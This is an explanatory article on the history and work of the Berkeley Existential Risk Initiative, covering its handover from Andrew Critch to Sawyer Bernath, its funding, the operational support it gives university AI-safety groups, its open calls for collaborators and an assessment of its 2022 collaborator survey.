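# The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative under Sawyer Bernath: the handover from Andrew Critch and the university collaborations

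## How did BERI pass from Andrew Critch to Sawyer Bernath?

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a US public charity that gives free services and support to university research groups working to reduce existential risk. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. *Intro to Existential Risk Talk/Workshop*, a Tufts Effective Altruism event where BERI's then director spoke, gave AI, pandemics, climate change and nuclear war as examples. Many of the researchers BERI supports work on AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm.

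Andrew Critch, a mathematician turned AI safety researcher, founded BERI as a charity in 2017. Sawyer Bernath, a former production manager, ran it from around the start of 2020 until 2024. Some of BERI's first money came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Much of the public record on BERI is still on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site.

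BERI "doesn't have a lot of external coverage", according to Issa Rice, who compiled Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* mainly from BERI's blog and reports. Nearly every published figure about BERI comes from the charity itself, its funders or the two men who ran it.

### A charity to work around university bureaucracy

Critch, BERI's founder, lists on his website a doctorate in mathematics from the University of California, Berkeley, a year as an algorithmic stock trader at a large firm, and a research fellowship from 2015 to 2017 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit in Berkeley. Before BERI, he had also co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on decision-making. From 2017 to 2021 he worked full time at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an AI safety research group at UC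 Berkeley. CHAI was also BERI's first client, so Critch knew the client's frustrations first-hand.

In March 2017 Critch asked the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations from people in the EA movement, for $50,000. The fund paid $14,838.02, all it had at the time, and two other sources of EA money made up the difference. In the fund's *March 2017* payout report, its manager gave two main reasons for the grant. A charity independent of any university could help several organisations and move faster than a university could. The manager also trusted Critch, writing, "I know Critch and believe he can make this happen." BERI had been a legal entity for about a month, so the manager had little other evidence to judge it by.

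Within months, BERI set out a fuller plan in a grant proposal to Open Philanthropy, a large US grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. It expected to work mainly with universities, because many of the researchers it wanted to help worked there (BERI, 2017). It would focus on AI safety for the time being, because its leaders had experience in that field. BERI had a short track record, which included finding an event coordinator for CHAI's first conference when university staff were unavailable and lending CHAI a web developer. It consisted of a volunteer executive director, a part-time operations manager, a part-time IT consultant and a few contractors. It had roughly $50,000 available, part of it pledges and a loan.

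The proposal budgeted $162,490 for BERI's core operations over a year and a half, and $241,400 for contractors for CHAI. In July 2017 Open Philanthropy granted the sum of the two, $403,890, but did not fund an optional $245,810 for expansion. On its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* grant page, Open Philanthropy said its impression was that academic institutions often struggle to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative help. It valued BERI insofar as BERI could supply that help to CHAI, and thought it plausible that other institutions would benefit later. This was a fairly narrow endorsement, since the grant was for a service to one research group.

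Critch's exit from day-to-day management was already a possibility in BERI's first year. The proposal described an executive director, unnamed but matching Critch in every detail, who was a full-time AI safety researcher and wanted to spend "at most one day per week" managing the charity. BERI therefore asked for money to employ a part-time deputy director, who it said might replace the executive director in the future.

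### The grants programme outgrows the support work

Under the 2017 proposal, BERI would "occasionally" give researchers financial help. But on 25 September 2017 it announced a grants programme and its first two grants, $100,000 each to MIRI and to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In December the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn gave the programme about $5 million, according to Timelines Wiki. That was about twelve times the Open Philanthropy grant that paid for BERI's staff and its work with CHAI.

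From then on BERI did two quite different jobs. It provided operational help that involved little money, such as finding a contractor, running payroll or getting a website fixed, and it made grants large enough to matter to the recipients. Between December 2017 and March 2018, CFAR alone received $1 million in three grants, including $800,000 to help buy a permanent venue and $100,000 to develop the online forum LessWrong. BERI also gave smaller sums to academic conferences, such as $20,000 for a meeting on AI, ethics and society. In June 2018 it opened a round of "Project Grants" for individuals whose work would need less oversight than a typical contractor's.

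The grant-making relied on Critch personally, and he had close ties to some of the recipients, having co-founded CFAR and worked at MIRI until 2017. In January 2018 BERI incorporated a separate body, the BERI Support Fund, to add oversight of grant-making, though it remains unclear how the fund would do this, and the entry in Rice's timeline is marked "how?". Critch was still gathering evidence on possible recipients at the end of that year. In an EA Forum post on 9 December 2018, he asked readers for information on three organisations that BERI might fund.

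### Tallinn's grants leave BERI

BERI hired Bernath in about the middle of 2019. That date is inferred from his later job advertisement, *BERI is hiring a Deputy Director* (sawyer, 2022), which called the new post BERI's first "core" hire since his own, "3 years ago". Core staff run BERI itself, while everyone it took on in between worked inside a particular research group. Before joining BERI, Bernath earned a physics degree at Tufts University and then worked in manufacturing, as production manager at an optics company and head of production at a robotics firm.

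The dates suggest that BERI gave up the larger of its two jobs within weeks of Bernath's arrival. On 27 August 2019 Griffes (2019) shared a notice from BERI's website on the EA Forum under the title *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*. BERI planned to pass its part in Tallinn's grants to organisations on to "one or more other teams and/or processes" separate from itself. Critch, whom BERI described as instrumental in those grants, would oversee the transfer and probably go on advising Tallinn independently. Tallinn would keep funding work on existential risk through other bodies.

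The notice covered only grants to organisations with US charitable status, not grants to individuals. BERI would continue to administer individual grants attached to its collaborations, which are standing arrangements to give university groups or academics free services and support. It had not decided whether it would again ask Tallinn to pay for open competitions for individuals, as it had in autumn 2018. In 2019, then, BERI stopped choosing which charities Tallinn's money should go to but continued to handle grant money.

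The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) soon emerged as the successor. On 9 September, Griffes added that it seemed to be running some of Tallinn's organisational grants and that applications were open until 4 October. SFF says its initial funding in 2019 was a grant of about $2 million from BERI's organisational grants programme, using money Tallinn had donated. Critch established SFF with Tallinn's support and helped develop its allocation method, the S-Process, in which a team of recommenders assesses applicants and a utility-based system divides the money based on their assessments.

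Critch and the grant-making thus both moved from BERI's daily business to SFF. BERI had distributed Tallinn's money to others, but now it applied for support through SFF like any other charity. According to the EA Forum entry, it had received more than $1.6 million from SFF by July 2022. In its 2026 main round, SFF recommended a total of $549,000 in general support for BERI, from Tallinn and a second donor, Dustin Moskovitz.

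### The change of director

In February 2020 Critch published a notice on BERI's website, "Board and Staff Changes". The EA Forum entry cites it as the source for saying that Bernath has run BERI "since 2020", but gives only its title, author and month. Neither the entry nor the grant pages and biographies from the same period give Critch's reasons. The one-day-a-week limit from 2017 and his new work at SFF are not evidence of what he decided in 2020 or why, though both make it easy to guess that he wanted more time for research.

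The exact date of the handover is also uncertain. *Sawyer Bernath*, a biography published by FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation on whose board he sits, says he was executive director from 2019 to 2024. The 2020 date is also credible, because the revision history of the EA Forum entry shows that Bernath added it himself on 20 July 2022. He may have taken over late in 2019, with the public notice following in February. Or the biography may count his whole time at BERI under his final title, including some months in 2019 when Critch was still in charge. The available evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, so the handover can only be dated to about the turn of 2020.

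Critch stayed on as president, as a volunteer. His website puts the time this takes at about an hour a month in his list of affiliations, but about an hour a week in the text beneath it. Both are well below the ceiling of a day a week that the executive director had set in 2017. He describes BERI as a non-profit he founded, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund's biography of him uses "co-founded" without naming anyone else. Neither his title nor his hours show how much say he kept over BERI's direction, since even an hour a week could be enough for a good deal of governance.

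### What was left for Bernath to run

Bernath inherited the university work, which was the older of BERI's two jobs and stayed funded through the change of director. Open Philanthropy recommended $705,000 over two years for BERI's continued work with CHAI, including a year of pay for machine learning researchers whom BERI employed. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* entry dates the grant to November 2019, after the announcement about Tallinn's grants and before Critch's notice. The sum was large for BERI's support work, well above the $403,890 that had launched the CHAI collaboration and also paid for the core staff.

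With most of the grant-making gone, helping university researchers was no longer a sideline to a multi-million-dollar grants programme, and it required a different kind of director. Choosing between charities depends on judgement about research and a donor's trust, both of which Critch had. Helping researchers involves hiring people quickly and keeping the paperwork in order, which is closer to a production manager's work. Nobody involved has publicly explained the appointment, so the match between Bernath and the job may have been deliberate or lucky.

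By July 2022, BERI's emphasis had moved to working with universities, as Bernath's edit to its EA Forum entry that month shows. The entry had defined BERI as a non-profit that takes on "ethical and legal responsibility" for projects important to reducing existential risk, which could cover almost anything, including grants. Bernath changed the definition to a charity that "collaborates with university research groups" and provides them with free services and support. This was much closer to what Critch had proposed to Open Philanthropy five years earlier than to what BERI was doing in 2018, when it was helping CFAR to buy a building.

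The one real extension of the 2017 plan was support for institutions other than CHAI, which had been BERI's main client from the start. Open Philanthropy had treated this as a plausible next step, and around the handover it began to fund it, recommending $150,000 in general support to help BERI "establish new collaborations". The grant probably dates from January 2020, because a later grant text that Longterm Wiki reproduces refers to Open Philanthropy's "January 2020 support for BERI". If so, the money arrived about a month before Critch's notice, and Bernath became responsible for spending it.

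## What does BERI do for a university research group?

BERI takes on jobs that are slow, awkward or impossible to do through a university's administration. Bernath wrote in a February 2022 EA Forum post, *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?*, that faster and more flexible operations make a research group more effective and improve morale by unblocking tasks and projects that the researchers care about (sawyer, 2022).

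BERI first made the morale argument in its 2017 grant proposal, during its first year. It hoped that cheap help would, for some researchers, make the difference between "feeling like a typical academic" and feeling that the people around them believed in their work. It's hard to know how much weight to give this, because researchers are presumably pleased when their website is fixed the same day, but that may not change their research.

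University pay rules can hold up research even when the money is there. In July 2022 Jeff Kaufman, a programmer and blogger, published *Hiring Programmers in Academia*, based on what an anonymous professor had told him about trying to hire a software engineer. The university would pay a full-time engineer at most about $100,000 a year, while a senior engineer at Google earned about $350,000. A grant didn't help, because the university applied its own pay rules whatever the source of the money. Some universities also expect a professor to choose from internal candidates or make a strong case that none of them has the skills. Temporary positions were easier, and might have allowed pay of $180,000 to $270,000 without benefits. When the post appeared on the EA Forum, a reader asked whether solving this kind of problem was part of BERI's purpose.

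### Purchases, contractors and embedded staff

The simplest thing BERI does for a research group is buy what it needs. In its 2023 call for new partners, BERI gave equipment, software and food as common examples, along with access to an Uber account for travel. Bernath's examples from 2022 included monthly software subscriptions and goods from suppliers that a university doesn't deal with. Most of these cost little, but the university's purchasing procedure makes them hard to buy. In 2017 BERI hoped to eventually offer "essentially any amenity that a company could provide to its staff", including office snacks, help with booking travel and grants to bring in visiting researchers.

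Some purchases are much larger. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,126,160 for BERI to help CHAI set up its own computing cluster and pay for computing resources and a part-time system administrator.

BERI also finds and pays people for work that a group needs only now and then. Bernath listed software engineers, graphic designers, web developers and copy editors, and he described paying contractors in other countries as a separate service. The 2017 plan for CHAI included an illustrator for papers and talks, an event coordinator, a typesetter for LaTeX (software for formatting technical papers), and a generalist for odd jobs such as researching design firms.

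BERI hired engineers because of career incentives as well as hiring speed. Young academics advance mainly by publishing, so they gain little from preparing a group's code for release or reproducing someone else's results in a usable form. An engineer who wants to work in industry may be glad to have done both. This reason would apply even at a university that could hire quickly.

Some of the people BERI hires are embedded staff, who work within one research group for months or years. Open Philanthropy recommended $250,000 for BERI to hire machine learning engineers for CHAI, after conversations with professors and students persuaded it that CHAI could make more progress with more engineering support. BERI also advertised for a full-time engineer to work with the Autonomous Learning Laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The engineer would write a software library for Seldonian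 algorithms, which are machine learning algorithms that let users build in safety constraints. The library was meant for both companies and academics.

### A research assistant for a month, on two days' notice

One of Bernath's examples was hiring a research assistant for a month on two days' notice. He described it in only one line, but BERI's 2017 proposal and later job advertisements show roughly how such a hire would work.

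The research group asks BERI for help. Under the 2017 procedure, a partner came to BERI with a gap it had already identified, and the two discussed whether BERI could fill it. The executive director then vetted the task for impact and "replaceability", which presumably meant whether someone else would do it anyway, and consulted BERI's advisers. In early 2022 Bernath was BERI's only full-time core employee, so he could approve a request without waiting for a colleague to review it. BERI had argued in 2017 that being small let it make quick decisions about money and staff.

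BERI then takes on the assistant as a contractor or part-time employee. Since the university isn't the employer, its rules on recruitment and pay shouldn't apply. Two days leaves almost no time to advertise, so the group probably has someone in mind already, or BERI turns to someone it has used before. In 2017, BERI expected to build up a network of contractors for later projects. It also had a policy of trying people out on small projects, typically for two months, before offering them larger ones. A one-month job is shorter than that trial, which limits the damage if the assistant is a poor choice.

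BERI pays the assistant, and the group decides what the assistant does each day. BERI lent CHAI a web developer under this arrangement in 2017. Smitha Milli, who had created and run CHAI's website before starting her doctorate, wrote that she or a colleague could email him a request and he would usually finish it that day, with almost no oversight. BERI printed her testimonial in a grant application, so it was bound to be favorable, but it does show that she and her colleagues could give him instructions without involving BERI's staff each time.

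Bernath didn't say how long a university would take to make the same hire, so we can't tell how much time the two days saved. The people BERI helps do complain about university processes. One respondent to BERI's January 2022 survey called them "incredibly painful or impossible" without its help. Gianna Kone, an administrator at Berkeley, said CHAI's first conference had a staffing gap because of short notice and because the event fell outside normal working hours. Kaufman's account suggests that BERI's advantage on pay may be smaller for a month's work than for a permanent job, since universities already allow higher rates for temporary staff. When a group needs an assistant within days, speed probably matters more than pay.

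### Who pays for free help

The research group pays nothing because donors fund BERI. Some of the money is general support, which BERI can use for any part of its work. Open Philanthropy recommended $100,000 in general support in 2022. This money can pay the core staff, whom every group relies on, and presumably also covers small purchases for groups without dedicated funding.

Donors also fund particular collaborations, as Open Philanthropy did for CHAI's engineers and computing cluster. In April 2022 Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, gave $40,000 for BERI's work with David Krueger, a professor who researches AI safety. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for the engineer at Amherst through a grant for that project alone.

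The same offer of free help can be worth very different amounts to different groups. The grant for CHAI's cluster was about 28 times the grant for Krueger. Donors also do some of the judging of how useful the work is. When a reader asked how useful the Amherst library would be for AI safety, BERI answered that it knew of no public discussion, but that the fund's decision to pay for the work might count as evidence.

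In October 2023 (the date given by Longterm Wiki), BERI received $70,000 for the collaboration programme as a whole. Open Philanthropy recommended the grant so that BERI could accept a larger 2024 cohort from the groups and academics who applied to its open call. Unlike the grants for CHAI and Krueger, this one let BERI choose whom to help.

BERI relies on donors, which limits how long it can promise to employ someone. It had at least a year's funding for the engineer at Amherst, and could extend the job only if it raised more. In April 2026 it advertised a six-month job as an assistant for a robotics safety laboratory at Princeton, for ten hours a week at $35 to $50 an hour. There was a "strong expectation" of an extension if fundraising succeeded. BERI may be able to hire faster than a university, but it can't offer the job security that Kaufman says partly makes up for low university pay.

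Donors also have to pay for BERI itself. Core operations made up about 40% of its 2017 request to Open Philanthropy. BERI was new then, and finding and managing contractors was a large part of what it offered, which may explain the high share. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum entry, BERI had received more than $7 million from Tallinn and more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy. Those figures combine general support with money for collaborations, and Tallinn's probably includes money for the old grants programme, so they don't show what the university work cost.

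### A deputy director's year

Elizabeth Cooper joined BERI as deputy director in about April 2023, doubling its full-time core staff to two. In October 2024, when BERI was looking for another deputy, she published a breakdown of how she had spent her working time over the previous twelve months in *BERI is Hiring* (elizabethcooper, 2024). She was trying to attract applicants, but the figures should be fairly reliable because BERI's staff "obsessively" track their time.

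| Share of time | Type of work | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | Direct support of university collaborations | Check-in calls, hiring rounds, payments, reimbursements, purchasing |
| 23% | General management and administration | Near-daily meetings with the executive director, strategic planning, board meetings |
| 15% | Finance | Approving card payments, budgeting, preparing for the annual audit |
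| 8% | External communications | Annual report, blog and forum posts, website |
| 5% | Professional development | Newsletters, conferences, seminars |
| 14% | Everything else | Human resources, fundraising, special projects, travel |

Cooper spent only about a third of her time working directly for the research groups, and she expected a new deputy to spend a similar share, 30% to 40%. Some of the rest supported the groups indirectly, because BERI can buy a laboratory's equipment quickly only if someone approves the card payment and keeps accounts that will pass an audit. Cooper had a background in accounting and did more of this financial work than BERI had planned, so she thought it might take up 5% to 20% of her successor's time. Her figures leave out the executive director and the embedded staff, whose job is to work for the groups, so they can't be used to work out what share of BERI's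 total effort reached researchers.

Over two weeks, Cooper logged 80 time entries, ranging from one minute to two and a half hours. She rarely spent more than half a day on one project. About half of her work was unplanned, including new requests from researchers and projects that BERI had been meaning to do.

This is probably why the service is hard to scale. Someone who may have to arrange a hire within two days needs spare time during the week, and every new group brings more requests that can't be scheduled in advance. When Bernath advertised for a deputy in July 2022, he noted that he was running BERI alone and supporting 22 research groups. By January 2024, BERI had two full-time core staff and 37 university groups (BERI, 2024), so each staff member had slightly fewer groups than Bernath had supported alone.

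The deputy's job has since grown. In 2026 Cooper, by then executive director, advertised it as "what would be five or six roles at a larger organization". It covered legal coordination and compliance across borders, as well as fiscal sponsorship, in which BERI houses projects that are not themselves charities.

### Would other causes need a BERI?

Software subscriptions and copy editors are useful in any field, so Bernath asked in his February 2022 post whether university researchers working on global poverty or animal welfare would benefit from the same service. He also gave some possible reasons they might not.

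Universities might do more high-impact work on existential risk than on other causes. Bernath said he knew less about the other fields and particularly wanted opinions on this. He also wondered whether existential risk researchers met more bureaucracy because they were "always trying to do crazy non-publishable things" that confused their universities, but he thought this unlikely. Or charities like BERI might already exist for the other causes, in which case BERI would get in their way.

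Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, replied that the effective altruism movement's university work was mostly longtermist, meaning aimed at improving the long-run future. His impression was that its work on other causes generally happened outside universities, or in groups that lacked the organisation and authority to sign big contracts. University programmes on those causes were typically either one or two professors in a department or large programmes only loosely connected to effective altruism. He couldn't think of an equivalent to the Future of Humanity Institute or the Global Priorities Institute, two research centres at Oxford, but he invited others to correct him.

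Bernath answered that a service like BERI's need not be limited to large groups. He wrote that BERI already helped some individual professors and had had "some positive impact doing so". He gave no examples, but the grant for the collaboration with Krueger came two months later. If BERI can usefully help one professor, the lack of large institutes is a weak reason to rule out other causes. Serving scattered individuals may still cost more, since a charity has to learn a new university's rules for almost every person it helps.

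Another commenter, Aaron Gertler, suggested asking J-PAL, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that works with hundreds of development researchers. He thought J-PAL already provided some kinds of support, but guessed that much of what BERI did would not overlap with it. Wildeford had been talking about poverty research within the effective altruism movement, but J-PAL's network shows that universities do far more of it than the movement does. The case for a poverty version of BERI therefore depends on what help those university researchers already get and whether a donor would pay for the rest. Bernath called Gertler's suggestion "a great idea", but had not yet asked J-PAL and didn't think he knew anyone there.

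## How did BERI look for new partners from 2020 to 2023?

From 2020, university researchers could apply for BERI's help through public calls on the EA Forum. Bernath posted the first of these, *BERI seeking new collaborators* (sawyer, 2020), on 6 May 2020, a few months after he took over. In it, he offered BERI's free services to "a wider set" of university groups and projects. This was a few months into the COVID-19 pandemic, and he added that BERI was ready to help people try new ways of getting things done.

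BERI posted three more calls over the next three years. Cooper, who had become deputy director a few months earlier, posted the 2023 call with Bernath as co-author. The first call had no closing date, while the later ones gave researchers about six or seven weeks to apply.

| Date of call | Who could apply | Deadline | Universities named | Support BERI said it had provided since 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
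| 6 May 2020 | University-affiliated groups and individuals working on longtermist projects | None given | UC Berkeley, Oxford, Cambridge | Over $1 million |
| 29 April 2021 | As in 2020 | 20 June | UC Berkeley, Oxford, Cambridge "and elsewhere" | Over $2 million |
| 17 May 2022 | As in 2020 | 26 June | UC Berkeley, Oxford, Stanford, MIT "and elsewhere" | Over $4 million |
| 14 July 2023 | University-affiliated research groups and individual academics whose research fits BERI's mission | 31 August | UC Berkeley, Oxford, Stanford, MIT "and more" | Over $6 million |

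The dollar totals are too rough to show how fast the work was growing. If BERI rounded each one down to the nearest million, it provided from $1 million to $3 million of support between the 2021 and 2022 calls. BERI also gave no breakdown, so a single large purchase like CHAI's computing cluster could account for much of a year's increase. The later lists were only examples, so BERI may still have been working at Cambridge even though they omit it.

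### From "longtermist projects" to "trial collaborators"

BERI gave applicants more evidence about itself over successive calls for collaborators. In 2020 it offered little beyond a short description and a link to its FAQ. In 2021 it added examples of its services, and two commenters vouched for it, one calling it "a brilliant support". In *BERI is seeking new collaborators (2022)*, which also appeared on the forum LessWrong, Bernath linked to the results of a survey of existing collaborators and to an annual report on 2021. The 2023 call linked to survey results, a newer annual report and a one-page summary of the service.

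In the 2023 call, BERI also began describing the partners it wanted as "trial collaborators", and it invited academics whose research "aligns with BERI's mission". In the three earlier calls, it had asked for people working on longtermist projects. BERI gave no reason for either change. The new research criterion may have made little difference to who was eligible, because BERI's stated mission was still to improve civilisation's long-term prospects for survival and flourishing. Research that fits that mission is longtermist by most definitions, even if the researcher doesn't use the word.

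### How BERI chose among applicants

BERI asked for a university affiliation and a certain kind of project, but didn't explain in any of the four calls how it would choose among applicants who met both conditions. It also didn't say how many partners it wanted, how many people had applied in earlier years or how many of them it had accepted, so the calls don't show whether BERI turned most applicants away or took nearly everyone who qualified.

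Successful applicants became "eligible" for BERI's services, according to the calls from 2021 onwards. This probably means that they could make requests, and BERI would decide whether it could meet each one. A new partner therefore couldn't count on getting an engineer, for example, especially if no donor had funded one.

The terms of a trial are just as unclear. The word "trial" appears only in the title of the 2023 call, with nothing about how long a trial would last, whether trial collaborators would get less help than established ones, or how BERI would decide whether to keep them. There is no sign that BERI reused the two-month trial that was typical for its contractors in 2017.

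Funding seems to have limited how many groups BERI could accept in at least one year. Open Philanthropy's recommended grant to enlarge BERI's 2024 cohort is dated October 2023, more than a month after applications closed. If the cohort came from that summer's applicants, BERI may have accepted some of them only because it raised more money after they applied.

### From 14 collaborations to 37 groups

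BERI had 14 university collaborations in January 2022, when it surveyed people from all of them. Bernath put the number at 22 research groups on 18 July that year, and it had reached 37 by January 2024.

The open calls can't easily explain the first of those jumps. Applications for the 2022 call closed only 22 days before Bernath gave the figure of 22 groups, which left BERI little time to choose new partners and add them to its list. Some groups probably joined by another route. BERI's work with David Krueger, for example, had its own grant in April 2022, before that year's call opened. Part of the increase may also come from a change in what BERI counted, since one "collaboration" could cover several research groups.

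In January 2024 BERI reported that it had taken on twice as many new collaborators in 2023 as in any previous year. This is consistent with its other figures only if some groups had left or BERI counted its partners in different ways at different times. If the counts from 2022 are comparable, at least eight groups joined that year, so at least 16 would have joined in 2023. But the total rose by only 15 between July 2022 and January 2024, so at least one group must have left, and more than one if any others joined in the second half of 2022. BERI also didn't make clear whether the 37 included groups that were still on trial.

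### Why BERI didn't call itself an EA organisation

Applicants didn't have to belong to the effective altruism (EA) movement. When someone asked on the EA Forum whether BERI was an EA-aligned organisation, Bernath said he wouldn't disagree with anyone who called it one. BERI had shared an office for a year with the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, and had advertised jobs through 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation. Several past and present employees, including Bernath, considered themselves aligned with EA.

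Even so, he hadn't felt the need to state this on BERI's website. He thought the question could encourage people to sort each other into insiders and outsiders, and he worried that an EA label would make researchers who didn't identify with EA less likely to approach BERI. He was content to call BERI "EA friendly".

He had a similar concern about hiring. On 2 October 2020 he asked on the EA Forum, in *How important is it for new hires to be EA-aligned?*, whether employers should care if a candidate identified as an effective altruist. He had been on the hiring side of several searches at EA organisations where this mattered a fair amount. He was "pretty convinced" that a new hire should share the organisation's own values, so an animal charity should look for people who care about animals. But he wondered about a candidate who was passionate about animal welfare and thought EA's methods for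 comparing causes were pointless. The question got two comments.

### "EA is too reliant on personal connections"

Bernath returned to the subject on 1 September 2022 with a much longer post, *EA is too reliant on personal connections* (sawyer, 2022). He said his views were weakly held and came mostly from his experience of the existential risk part of EA.

Bernath began with evidence that the movement did depend on who knew whom. Several large donors, including Open Philanthropy, took no general applications and found most of their projects by searching and networking. Much of the money came from a few funders. Grant-makers also socialized with the people they funded to a degree that would be odd elsewhere, and he asked how many physicists live in a group house with the person who evaluates their grants. He acknowledged that some funders, such as SFF, did take applications.

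He trusted this part of the argument least, because he had no good way to compare EA with other communities. He also had to correct it twice. A grant manager at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which he had listed among the closed funders, told him that its fund welcomed applications. 80,000 Hours had apparently begun to accept requests to list vacancies on its job board, which he had described as closed to such requests.

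Bernath was more confident about the harms. People find it harder to see flaws in the views of someone they like, and harder still to point them out. An employer who hires friends of friends can trust them quickly, but may end up with an organisation that works only as long as everyone shares the same values. As the movement grows, personal connections reach a smaller share of it. People who feel out of place in the community may conclude that they should give up the work too.

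He was sure that some level of reliance on personal connections is harmful, but he didn't know what that level was or whether EA had passed it. Few people would dispute the claim, and it doesn't settle how much any particular funder or employer should change.

He nonetheless suggested that grant-makers take more open applications and publicise them outside EA, and that employers advertise more widely and be less dismissive of applicants from outside the movement. Bernath used BERI only as an example about hiring, writing that when he started there he shared EA's values but wasn't part of its community. He didn't mention BERI's calls for collaborators.

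### What commenters made of the argument

Bernath's forum profile shows 27 comments on the post, including his own replies, and two in total on the four calls for collaborators. Many commenters agreed with him at least in part. One had twice been rejected by a programme that preferred a reference from someone the organiser knew, but couldn't tell whether this was the reason. Bernath thought such a requirement sounded unhealthy in general. He preferred the approach of EA Funds, a group of grant-making funds, where knowing the fund managers was useful but not required.

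A commenter named David said that, in his experience, most large philanthropy depended more on inside connections than EA did, and that academic funders favoured people with qualifications from elite institutions who had learned how to appeal to evaluators. In EA, he said, a stranger could sometimes get attention, and potentially funding, by posting something useful on the forum. Bernath accepted that David probably knew more about other funders, and replied that if EA was less dependent on connections, it should try to stay that way and perhaps improve further.

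The best evidence against Bernath's hypothesis came from the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It had tried both an open call and a regranting programme, which relied on personal connections to find projects. A commenter pointed out that the fund had reported significantly better results from regranting. EA organisations might therefore rely on connections because they had tried the alternatives and found them worse. Bernath agreed that this counted against his hypothesis for grants. One fund's assessment of its own programmes, made within months of starting them, is limited evidence, as the commenter acknowledged.

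Readers also disagreed about how far personal networks can scale. One argued that they stop working above Dunbar's number, a proposed limit on how many relationships a person can maintain, often put at about 150. Another replied that people can also work with their contacts' contacts, which would raise the limit to roughly the square of that number, or 22,500. That estimate assumes that no two people share any contacts. Bernath complained that people in EA tend to have very similar networks, so the real figure would be far lower.

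The longest exchange was about hiring. A commenter whom Bernath addressed as Chris thought Bernath undervalued shared values, and saw no reason to risk bad hires to satisfy the movement's critics. Bernath answered that he also wanted employees who believed in the mission, but that knowing someone's friend was a poor test of belief. He expected fewer bad hires if employers looked for direct evidence that a candidate cared about the work.

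When someone suggested to him that people in EA also bring useful ways of thinking, he came close to answering his own question from 2020. He thought that EA employers often gave community membership significantly more weight than it deserved. He guessed that about half of the similarity they saw in how members thought was really a shared way of speaking and knowledge of the jargon.

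## Did the support make a difference, and what did BERI learn?

The most direct evidence on whether BERI's help mattered is a survey of the people who received it. In January 2022 BERI sent the survey to 58 of them, including at least one from each of its 14 university collaborations, and got 28 anonymous replies. On average, respondents said that 35% of the projects BERI had helped with would not have happened otherwise, and that another 54% would have happened more slowly or taken more of their own time and effort. The remaining 11% or so would apparently have gone at least as well without BERI.

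Respondents also said that BERI had made 1% of their projects slower or more difficult. Of the 23 people who answered the question, 22 put the share at zero and one put it at 20%, which averages to 0.9%.

### How far to trust the 35%

When choosing whom to survey, BERI deliberately favoured people it had helped recently. It had helped 47 of the 58 in 2021, and the rest included people who had worked with it especially closely before then. Someone who had tried BERI once in 2018 and lost interest was unlikely to get the survey.

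More than half of those asked, 30 people, didn't reply. The average would have fallen from 35% to about 17% if they had all answered zero, and risen to about 69% if they had all answered 100%. Both extremes are implausible, but a researcher for whom BERI had bought one software licence probably had less reason to reply than one for whom it had hired an engineer, so the true average is probably below 35%.

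The 35% is also an average over people, although BERI presented it as a share of projects. Suppose one researcher had 20 projects with BERI and said that 10% of them depended on its help, while another had only one project and said that it did. Averaging the two answers gives 55%, but only three of the 21 projects, or 14%, needed BERI. BERI acknowledged in a footnote that its simplified results assume an equal number of projects for each collaborator, "which is not the case". The 35% could be too high or too low, depending on whether the collaborators with the most projects gave lower or higher answers than the rest.

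The hardest problem is that respondents had to guess what would have happened without BERI. A professor may know that the university refused to pay a contractor, but not whether another charity or a more persistent administrator would have found a way round it. One respondent wrote, "I don't know if I could have set up" a particular organisation without BERI. Respondents also had an interest in keeping the free help. Anonymity made it easier to criticise BERI but did not remove that interest.

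The 54% is easier to believe, because researchers know from experience how long their university takes to approve a purchase or a hire. The survey gives good reason to think that BERI saved its users time, and weaker reason to think that a third of their projects would not have happened without it. Neither figure measures how much the projects reduced existential risk. The questions were about "projects", which could include a new website as well as a new research programme.

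### Praise for one contact, and a complaint about leaving

BERI published ten comments on what respondents liked. Most were about speed and ease, and one respondent appreciated BERI's willingness to support experimentation and how little of their time the paperwork took. Five of the ten specifically praised the respondent's contact at BERI. BERI had only one full-time core employee at the time, so that contact was probably often Bernath. If so, the comments are good evidence that he did the job well, but they also suggest that much of the service depended on him.

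Respondents left four comments on what they disliked, and two of them weren't really complaints. One person couldn't think of anything, and another wrote that "there isn't more of it". A third said BERI's advice was "generally 90% good", but they would sometimes have done better to follow their own intuition. BERI removed their example because it would have identified them, so there's no way to tell how much the bad advice mattered.

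The fourth complaint came from a respondent who had left an organisation that BERI supported, no longer qualified for help, and had to move their operations to a different organisation. They would have liked to stay with BERI, or at least to have its help for longer. Because BERI's collaborations are attached to groups and academics at universities, researchers who change jobs and take their projects with them can lose BERI's help at the same time as the university's.

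### What an outside reviewer thought

A reviewer with a background in institutional investment, who compared AI safety charities for potential donors each December, found BERI potentially quite attractive to fund in both 2020 and 2021. The reviewer thought university groups connected AI safety to mainstream academia but risked being inefficient, partly because they couldn't act independently of the central university. BERI offered donors a way to support such groups and deal with some of that inefficiency.

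This was mostly a judgement that BERI's model made sense. The reviewer usually compared the research an organisation had produced in a year with its budget, but BERI doesn't produce research. The papers it had helped with would also have been hard to count, because BERI was relaxed about getting credit and not everyone it supported mentioned it in their acknowledgements. The reviewer relied mainly on public information and a few questions to each organisation, and in 2021 warned readers to assume a possible conflict of interest with any of the organisations reviewed.

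Under BERI's 2017 procedure, the executive director was meant to vet each task for impact. By 2021, BERI seemed to the reviewer very unlikely to refuse a request from a group it supported unless the request was illegal or something similar. In practice, BERI exercised its judgement mainly when it chose a group, and the reviewer advised donors who disliked its choice of groups to give elsewhere.

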